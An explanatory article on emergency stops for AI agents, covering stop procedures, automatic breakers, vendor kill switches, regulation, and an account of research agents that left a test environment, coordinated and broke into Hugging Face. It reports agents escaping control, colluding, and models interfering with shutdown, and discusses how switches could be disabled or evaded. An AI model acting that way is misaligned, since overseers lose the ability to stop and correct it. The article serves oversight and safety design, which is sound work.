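Take again the sixty mistaken refunds that the shop's agent paid in an hour. A full stop has nine steps:

1. An employee notices the refunds in the log and triggers the stop. A monitor's alert or an automatic breaker could do the same.
2. The control system checks that she has the authority to stop this agent.
3. It spreads the command to every server that runs a copy of the agent.
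4. The servers refuse new work, so the next complaint goes to a human employee.
5. They end the conversations in progress, or drain them, which means letting them finish.
6. The shop revokes the agent's credentials for the payment system and the order database.
7. It cuts the agent's network links, including the link to the model.
8. An employee checks with the payment company that no more refunds are going out.
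9. After fixing the error and correcting the records, the shop restores service.

The shop doesn't have to follow this order strictly. Blocking the refund tool at the gate takes only a moment and prevents further losses while employees deal with the rest.

An emergency stop works only if something triggers it. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, argues that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Test results support him. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

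Outsiders may be the first to notice that an agent is causing harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. One suggestion is to make an agent's traffic easy to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to what it sends, which would let the victim of a runaway agent know whom to contact.

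A stop command takes time to reach servers that check for it only at intervals. The demonstration agent in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) calls a tool five times a second. If its server checked the stop setting every 30 seconds, the agent could make up to 150 more calls after the order. Hemingway has the agent's program check the setting before every action, so at most the call already in progress goes through. The setting should be on the control path.

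The servers also need to stop accepting new jobs before they end the ones already running. Many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it could restart the agent within seconds.

Revoking credentials may take several steps. With software from Okta, which manages logins for companies, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server to stop the agent from getting new access tokens. A token the agent already holds may work until it expires, unless the service that accepts it checks whether it has been revoked. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep making payments for most of an hour. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to give credentials the shortest lifetime that works.

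The NCSC also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" at any time. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains that stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, and that operators should be able to restrict its network access and interrupt its connection to the model. Once disconnected from the model, the agent can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started keeps running. Cutting off network access stops that script from reaching the payment system, though it may go on deleting files on the machine it runs on.

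### Instructions already sent

Suppose the agent requests a refund at 14:00:00, the gate approves it, and the payment company accepts it a second later. At 14:00:02, the employee stops the agent. The customer still gets her money, because the payment company received a valid instruction and knows nothing about the stop. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a similar case and advises businesses to find out whether such a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop.

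Holding refunds until the evening helps only if the stop also covers the queue. An employee who stops the agent at noon still has to remove the morning's refunds from the queue. In AISI's case, stopping the tests could not by itself withdraw the malicious code the agent had already proposed.

A badly timed stop can also cause a refund to be paid twice. If the server ends the agent's program after it pays a refund but before it records the payment, the shop's records still show the refund as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after the restart. The shop can prevent this by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment company reject any number it has already received.

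### Immediate and controlled stops

Factories have long dealt with half-finished work. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then removes it. A category 2 stop leaves the power on even after the machine is at rest. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

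An immediate stop isn't always the safest. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after losing power, while a motor that still has power can brake it. Similarly, an agent that loses its connection halfway through updating an address may leave the old address in one database and the new one in another. A controlled stop would let it finish the update and save its work before it loses its credentials.

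But a controlled stop gives a misbehaving agent more time to act, so it suits cases where the step in progress is harmless. In the refund example, the next payment is probably as wrong as the last sixty, so the shop should block payments immediately and let the agent finish its replies to customers. A time limit is also sensible, so that the server ends the program if the agent hasn't finished after ten seconds.

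MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, advises its customers to decide in advance what a soft and a hard stop mean for each critical agent. This is good advice because it avoids a debate during an incident.

A pause resembles a category 2 stop. Buildkite is a company whose "agents" are ordinary programs that build and test software. Customers can stop a whole fleet of them, either gracefully or by force, according to its *Bulk stop agents* (2024). *Pausing and resuming individual agents*, also from Buildkite, explains that customers can pause an agent so that it keeps running but receives no new jobs, which lets engineers examine its environment. Pausing an AI agent would preserve the same kind of evidence, but it is safe only if the agent has lost its credentials and network links, because a paused program still has everything it needs to continue.

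### An automatic breaker

An automatic breaker is in one of three states. The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows through a closed switch. A closed breaker therefore lets traffic through, whereas a safeguard that fails closed stops it. A provider could use these rules:

```
CLOSED:     let all requests through
            15 or more flags in a five-minute window:   go to OPEN

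OPEN:       refuse all requests and alert the staff
            after 10 minutes:                           go to HALF-OPEN

HALF-OPEN:  let one request in ten through as a test
            after 10,000 test requests:
                fewer than 10 flags:                    go to CLOSED
                10 or more flags:                       go to OPEN
```

Suppose the service receives 10,000 requests in each window and its filter normally flags 0.05% of them, so the provider expects 5 flags. The actual number varies. If flags are independent of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 15 or more is

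P(15 or more) = Σ e^(−5) × 5^k / k!, summed over k = 15, 16, 17 … ≈ 0.000226

That is one window in about 4,400. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so chance alone would trip the breaker about once every 15 days. The table compares other limits and includes an attack that triples the flags to an average of 15 per window.

| Trip at | False trips by chance | Chance of tripping in the attack's first window |
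|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | Every 2.6 hours | 93% |
| 12 flags | Every 15 hours | 82% |
| 15 flags | Every 15 days | 53% |
| 20 flags | Every 28 years | 12% |

With a limit of 15, the breaker would trip within three windows of this attack 90% of the time. A false trip, however, makes the provider refuse 20,000 requests while the breaker is open, and another 90,000 during the 50 minutes it takes to collect 10,000 test requests by letting one in ten through. Over 15 days, these refusals come to about 0.25% of all traffic, five times as much as the filter itself flags. For most services, a tripped breaker should therefore do something milder than refuse everyone, such as switch to stricter filters or a weaker model. At the kettle shop, it could block refunds while the agent keeps answering questions.

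The half-open state was designed for faults that show up at once, such as a database that answers no calls, so a handful of test requests is enough to detect them. Flags are so rare that a small test can't reliably show whether an attack has ended. If the attack were still going on, 1,000 test requests would produce 1.5 flags on average, with a 22% chance of none. With 10,000 test requests, and a rule that the breaker closes only if fewer than 10 are flagged, the chance of closing it too early falls to 7%.

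### Why flags arrive together

Real flags are not independent, because someone whose question triggers the filter often rephrases it and tries again. If every such person triggers three flags in the same window, the average can still be 5 flags per window, but the breaker trips by chance about every three hours instead of every 15 days.

A news event can also cause a burst of flags. After a poisoning case, thousands of people may ask how the poison works, and the filter may flag twenty of them in five minutes although none means any harm. An attack produces bursts too, since one person may send dozens of variations on a forbidden request. The breaker can't distinguish the curious public from an attacker by the number of flags alone.

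Ordinary growth in traffic can also trip the breaker. If the number of requests doubles in the evening, the provider expects 10 flags per window, and a fixed limit of 15 trips the breaker about once an hour. The provider should therefore let the limit rise with traffic. Counting the accounts behind the flags, instead of the flags themselves, would keep one persistent user from tripping the breaker. The provider can also estimate false trips better from several months of real windows than from the Poisson formula. Even then, an employee should read a sample of the flagged requests before keeping a service closed for long.

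The choice of signal matters as much as the limit. Hemingway retells an account of four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days while every health check passed. The operators noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. The story comes from a blog post and may not be accurate, but the failure is plausible. A breaker triggered by errors would never have tripped. If the spending was even, at about $4,300 a day, a daily limit of $1,000 would have stopped the agents within six hours.

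### When the stop command can't get through

A server that loses contact with the control path can't detect whether anyone has ordered a stop. It can keep running or stop as a precaution.

Cloudflare's *External Emergency Disconnect*, though not an AI product, is an example of the first choice. Cloudflare runs a network through which companies connect their employees' devices. A company can set up its own server with a disconnect setting, which the devices check at intervals, so the stop works even when Cloudflare's systems are down. If a device can't reach the server or verify its certificate, it keeps its current setting. This is reasonable for office laptops, because a broken server would otherwise cut off the whole staff. If an agent that pays out money worked this way, anyone able to block the signal could prevent the stop.

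Alternatively, the agent's permission can expire unless it is renewed. Suppose the refund agent's credential lasts ten minutes and the control system renews it every minute. If contact breaks off, the agent can make payments for at most ten more minutes, even if no stop command reaches it. Outages of up to nine minutes don't interrupt the agent, but longer ones stop every healthy agent as well as any faulty ones. The shop therefore has to choose a credential lifetime that is longer than its usual outages but shorter than the time it is willing to let a faulty agent run.

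As with filters, the shop can choose separately for each function and have only refunds stop when the credential expires. An expiring permission wouldn't suit an agent that runs a hospital's cooling, because stopping the agent can cause harm. Its safe state might be a simple thermostat that takes over when the agent stops responding.

The default setting should be tested separately. Hemingway recommends that agents fail closed, but in his first example, the agent keeps running if the stop setting is missing. If someone mistypes the agent's name when setting the switch, the program finds no setting for the real name and carries on. The example also reads the setting from an environment variable, which people outside a running program normally can't change. For real use, Hemingway suggests an external database, which lets people change the setting while the agent runs, but a mistyped name would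 still fail to stop it.

Some proposals would build into hardware a permission that expires. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence. An authority could then stop a chip by not renewing its licence, even if its owner refused to cooperate. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all leading chips had it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips among possible controls at data centres. Slow connections would hinder the largest models, which need many chips working together, without affecting smaller jobs. A licence system would also fail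 closed, so an outage at the licensing authority could halt every service that depends on such chips.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who can stop a company's agents can also hold the company to ransom. Broad switches are the most attractive targets, because one stolen login could cut off thousands of customers. An attacker might also disable the switch so that the victim can't interrupt an attack, or forge another agent's identity so that the victim stops the wrong agent. Even an outsider can trip the breaker described above by sending fifteen forbidden prompts in five minutes, which can shut out everyone else for an hour.

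Making an emergency stop more convenient also increases the risk of misuse. According to MuleSoft, customers can trigger its switch from the chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams as well as from its own console. This lets an engineer respond immediately on a Saturday away from work, but a thief with access to her chat account might also be able to trigger the switch.

Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against a single stolen account, but it takes longer. Suppose each person on call has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes. If either of two people can order the stop, the chance that at least one responds in time is 99%. If both have to approve it, the chance falls to 81%. With three people on call and approval needed from any two, it rises to about 97%, and an attacker would still need to steal two accounts.

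The number of approvals needed for a stop should depend on how much damage a mistaken one would do. One employee should be able to freeze a single agent without approval, while shutting down a model version for all customers justifies a second person's approval. Lifting a stop should also take two people, because an attacker who can restart an agent can undo the stop, and waiting a few more minutes seldom does much harm.

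The agent must not have access to any of these accounts. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### What the products promise

Several companies now sell emergency stops for agents. Their speed and reliability are untested vendor claims.

Nvidia's Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor on the server's network connection. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry as sitting on the agent's only path to the model. It checks the traffic against the customer's rules and reads the memory of the environment the agent runs in. An agent that took over the main processor would still have no control over Sentry, which could cut the agent's link to the model. This is an advantage over a switch that runs on the same processor as the agent.

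NVIDIA claims that Sentry contains an agent within milliseconds. Even if this is right, that time can be counted only from the moment Sentry recognises a violation. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* explains that Sentry is not a universal off switch, because it enforces boundaries that someone has set in advance. If those boundaries allowed the agent to pay refunds, the sixty wrong refunds would still have gone through.

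MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. The company argues that on most platforms, the only option is to shut down the software that runs all the agents, including those working properly. It claims its own stop applies to every model proxy (a server that passes agents' requests to a model) at once and holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

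MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a more limited feature. It works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and they have to install the blocking rule separately on each model proxy. If the shop installed the rule on only three of its four proxies, a quarantined agent could still reach a model through the fourth. The rule also matches an agent's identity character by character, so the shop has to configure identities consistently. A second rule flags agents for suspicious behaviour, but a person has to order the quarantine.

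CrowdStrike, another security company, announced a similar switch in November, meant to stop an agent, keep it from relaunching and bar it from the company's network. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that an authorised administrator has to trigger it, and that it initially works at the gateway, with stops on the agent's own machine to follow soon. Until then, the switch may not reach a program that doesn't use the gateway. Trust3 AI sells a switch that can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. This saves time at night, but an error in the score can stop a healthy agent.

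### Bringing service back

Emergency stop buttons on machines usually stay pressed until someone releases them, and machine safety standards require that releasing the button not restart the machine. A person has to give a separate start command. The same rule suits AI agents, because the end of an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has removed its cause.

At the kettle shop, employees first correct the instruction that led to the wrong refunds. They then compare the agent's records with the payment company's, resolve any refund that appears in only one of them, and look for scheduled tasks that would start automatically. If an attacker may have copied the agent's credentials, the shop issues new ones. The agent can then return with a low limit on refunds, which the shop raises over the following hours. A sudden return to full service could also overload the servers, since many customers will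 be waiting to try again.

MuleSoft claims that restoring an agent takes one step and returns it to the exact state it was in before the stop. This would make a mistaken stop easy to reverse, so employees would hesitate less when they weren't sure. But restoring the same state is a mistake if the agent was misbehaving. An agent that has read an outsider's planted instructions, for example, would still have them in its conversation. The shop should start such an agent with a fresh conversation, even though this loses the work in progress. Restoring an agent also can't undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as paying out money.

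### Rehearsing a stop

A switch that nobody has used may fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired password or a new server that nobody added to the list. MuleSoft advises customers to practise both a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't in production. In such a drill, the kettle shop could order a stop while a test agent pays one-cent refunds to the shop's own account, without warning the employees on duty. The shop should measure the time from the stop order to the last refund that the payment company receives, because the control panel may show success much earlier.

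Later drills should include faults. The organisers can disconnect one server, have an approver ignore the call, or block the control path to see whether the agent's permission expires. They can also stop the agent between a payment and its record, then check that the restarted agent doesn't pay twice. Test systems often have different credentials and network links from real ones, so the shop should eventually stop one real server at a quiet hour.

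The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run autonomous agents during office hours at first, when more people can intervene, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A successful emergency-stop drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would be good evidence that the shop is ready to extend its agents' hours.

A switch that worked in all of 20 independent drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Full drills are too disruptive to repeat hundreds of times, but a program can test single steps that often. For example, it could revoke a test credential every hour and check that the payment system rejects it. The people who run the drills have an interest in good results, so outside testers should order some of the stops and check the payment company's records themselves.

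## Who decides to stop a system, and how fast

A drill measures how long a stop takes once someone has ordered it. In a real incident, much of the delay can come before the order. A monitor or a person has to raise an alert, someone has to work out what it means, and someone with the authority has to order the stop. The people or programs that control the system then carry it out.

At the kettle shop, an employee who notices sixty refunds in an hour might need 20 minutes to establish that they are mistakes and another 30 to reach the manager who is allowed to switch off the agent. If the switch takes a minute, replacing it with one that takes a second shortens the whole response by less than 2%. Letting the employee block refunds without asking the manager shortens it by more than half and prevents about thirty mistaken refunds.

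### What OpenAI did with its alerts

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after leaving their test environment. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of its alerts and the decisions that followed.

| Date | Alert or finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
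| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service the agents had been using | Staff take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool detects unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Staff block the test from running at all |
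| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the family of research models involved has stopped | Staff lock down the models' weights |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family still in light use | Staff shut it down |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Responders traced the alert to the right test and found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The alert and much of the interpretation were therefore sound, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. A cybersecurity test is supposed to make agents behave like attackers, so network scanning may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

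Responders reacted more strongly on 5 July, when they found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They shut it down the same day and reported the underlying flaw to its developer, but two days later they repaired the service and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that the agents were communicating, or what this meant, although responders had found the messages on 27 June. Repairing the faulty service was sensible, but it did little to stop agents that were looking for ways out.

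Another clue came on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so a quicker response would not have helped there, but the agents were still active on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI doesn't say how long its staff spent understanding the alert, getting a decision or carrying it out, so outsiders can't tell which step most needed to be faster.

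Stopping everything took much longer than stopping the first run. OpenAI found the last version on 29 July, ten days after the alert and six days after staff reported that all work with these models had ended. Reports that a stop is complete are therefore worth checking, even when the people making them have strong reasons to be thorough.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since connected its monitors of agents' reasoning and actions to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

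Under this rule, a page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, about five hours before the first stops. If the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03. But OpenAI describes the rule for its reasoning monitors, while the alert on 19 July came from a separate security tool. The company should apply the same deadline to both, since either may detect an escape first.

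Whether the rule would have changed the June decision depends on what counts as a false alert. If an alert is false only when the reported behaviour didn't happen, staff would have had to pause the run, because the scanning was real. But if staff may also dismiss an alert because the behaviour seems harmless, the same people could have reached the same decision within 30 minutes. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring a pause whenever an agent has crossed a boundary, whatever its apparent purpose. It is working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

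Some pauses will be unnecessary. Suppose staff are paged 100 times in a month, 95 of those pages are false alarms, and staff can clear 80% of the false alarms in time. They then pause 19 harmless runs along with the five that should be paused. This is reasonable for internal tests, which can usually resume later with little lost except time. It would be much harder to accept for a service that customers are using, so a company can't simply apply the same rule to a released model.

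OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. This would help if the person on call is asleep or has no signal. It would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff answered the alert and decided to let the run continue. The design also has to keep the automatic stop active until someone decides to continue the test, because a person can tap "received" on a phone without having looked at the agent's work.

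A new protocol will set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. New tools are meant to let staff halt all tests of a given kind, or all tests that use a given type of agent, without searching for each one.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the company now monitors reasoning in far more of its research work than before. But OpenAI describes no test of the claim, and its staff made it after they had studied what the agents did. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false pages the system would have raised in the same weeks. Even if the claim is right, the page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. OpenAI already had an alert two weeks before the break-in,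 and that did not prevent it, so the new rule about pausing probably matters more than the improved monitoring.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led to the suspension of a model that Anthropic had already released. This seems to have been the first time such an order took a model away from all its users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received an order that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The government issued the order under its export-control powers, which cover technology as well as goods.

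The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't require it to cut off. Its other models stayed available, which must have spared many customers a complete interruption.

The order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The company believed the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

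Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and its statements give only one side of the dispute. Still, its finding that weaker models could do the same work is a serious objection to the order. The government may have had other information, but without published reasons, outsiders can't judge whether the order was proportionate.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after the order, first on Anthropic's own services and later through other companies' clouds. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

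Before the return, Anthropic added its classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique, and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to understand why the old ones justified a suspension.

Anthropic also made several promises:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that matter for national security and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic's technical staff to help.
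- The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic doesn't say which of these the government demanded in return for lifting the controls, and some of them extend earlier cooperation. Early access could prevent another sudden suspension, because testers who find a problem before release can delay the model before anyone depends on it. But the government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so early access doesn't guarantee that a suspension will be avoided.

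Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. American lawmakers have proposed several such laws, which differ considerably on who should make the decision.

### A federal power to order a stop

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It was still a proposal in November. The sponsors' draft, dated 13 July, would add a new section to the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security.

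The draft covers AI systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, if they also make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The kettle shop would be exempt, but a large software company that builds its products on someone else's model might not be.

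Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would set the details in rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which the draft defines as one of the following:

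- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

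The damage threshold is high, but the other grounds don't require any damage. The wording about unintended goals is very broad. For example, the shop's agent would be pursuing an unintended goal if it tried to please customers by refunding kettles that were never faulty. The draft's examples are more serious, and any order would have to be proportionate, but a narrower definition would leave less room for dispute.

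In another way the draft is too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in as support for the bill, but the agents were taking a test at the time. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and the company could reply that the test was still running. The draft also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype. The draft is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the gap.

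A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. This verification is one of the draft's best features because a company can believe in good faith that it has stopped everything and be wrong, as OpenAI's overlooked version on 29 July shows.

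The draft sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the stop. It relies on fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine would be about 15 times that. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which may not be enough to make the company comply if it thinks a stop would cost more.

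### A switch that the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch for advanced models sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it.

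Paul's objection stopped the shortcut but not the bill, and it doesn't show how a majority would vote. The bill's prospects were already poor, though. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on it or two other AI bills. Representative Thomas Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House, according to Feldgoise and colleagues.

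Leaving the switch with the company has a practical advantage, because its engineers know where the model is running and what depends on it. But a duty to have a switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could already stop the run and chose not to.

### California's proposals

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It did not itself require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

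*Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the questions for the experts, including whether an independent organisation should keep checking that a company's switch works. Another question was whether the legal definition of a critical safety incident should include a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face. Including it would avoid the gap in the federal draft.

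Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down in an emergency. State officials could order an immediate stop if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, so the company would have the first chance to act.

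This is a sensible division of labour, but the state can respond to a refusal only if it knows about the incident. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two days, so even a report made within 48 hours could have arrived as it ended. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' role until a week later. The state's power would be more useful against a danger that continues for days, such as a released model that many people are misusing.

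A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The experts recommend letting the state license auditors and withdraw their licences, and suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies. This would be clearly better than letting a company hire the people who decide whether its emergency stop works.

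None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, is likely to decide whether to sign any that pass.

### A stop button for ordinary use

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid, to design them so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

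Under Article 14, an employee who sees the software rejecting every applicant over fifty could stop it without a declared emergency or a government order. But the article deals with particular uses, so it wouldn't help an authority that wanted to suspend a general model for all its customers.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as machinery, that already fall under EU safety rules.

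| Power | Who may order a stop | Ground | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | The federal government | National security | – | Used on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | The department | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Loss of control over the system | – | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September 2026 |
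| California's recommendations | The state, if the company refuses to act | An emergency | Independent auditors | No law yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Usually the developer; outside bodies for some systems | Applies from December 2027 |

The federal draft would not have allowed the suspension of Fable 5 on the grounds that Anthropic describes. The Secretary could act only after a covered incident, and a jailbreak that finds minor software flaws is not one. This limit protects companies from orders based on weak suspicions. But if testers found a grave weakness before anyone had exploited it, the government would have to wait for an incident or use export controls, which involve a less transparent process.

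### Disruption, abuse and copies out of reach

The more organisations rely on a model, the more harm a sudden stop can do. TechRepublic reports that H.R. 9917 raises concerns about business continuity. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical applications, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first.

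Kennedy rejected this as a further delay and said he wanted a balance between innovation and public safety. Lieu and Moran's draft is more specific. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier model. Anthropic's older models were available in June, which suggests that this should work for many customers. But a hospital can switch quickly only if it has already tested its software with the other model, and a duty on the developer doesn't ensure that customers have done this testing.

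Supporters of the bill also dispute that a stop requirement would slow the industry. In a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the requirement to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier fields. A bank may well prefer an agent it can stop. This supports having a switch, but it doesn't show that companies would welcome one the government can use.

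A government could abuse the power to stop a system by using it to punish a company or favour its competitors. To prevent this, Kennedy would leave the switch in private hands. The draft of H.R. 9917 relies instead on checks after a stop order is issued. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the reasons for the order, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

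These checks are better than the process Anthropic describes, but they are slow. The Secretary has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, silence counts as a refusal, and the stop stays in force in the meantime. A company that files on the last permitted day could wait a week for an answer from the official who gave the order. If the order expired after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it, the Secretary could still stop a system quickly and the company would get an independent review sooner.

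An order to a company cannot stop copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The draft is aimed at hosted services and exempts organisations that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. On this issue, the sponsors' draft only tells the department to consider how a developer makes its weights available when deciding whom the law should cover.

This limits what the law could achieve, but it isn't a good reason to reject it. The companies it covers run many of the most capable models on their own servers, where a stop can work. Feldgoise and colleagues advise matching the intervention to the incident, which for copies elsewhere would mean turning to network operators or data centres. The draft gives the Secretary no power to order those companies to act unless they also meet its definition of a covered entity.

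## Recording and tracing behaviour

After an emergency stop, the operator has to find out what went wrong before restarting the agent. The kettle shop can see from the payment company's statement that sixty refunds went out in an hour, but not whether the cause was a new model version, an error in the shop's instructions or text that an outsider planted in an order note.

### From an investigator's questions to log fields

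METR has listed what an investigation into a misbehaving agent should establish. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies of the model. The kettle shop's questions are simpler, but they also determine what the log has to contain.

| Question | What the log needs |
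|---|---|
| Which model acted? | The model the shop asked for, the model that answered, and the version of the agent's program |
| On whose instruction? | The customer's account and message, and the version of the shop's standing instructions |
| With which permissions? | The credential used and what it allowed at the time |
| What did the filters find? | Each filter's version, score, threshold and verdict |
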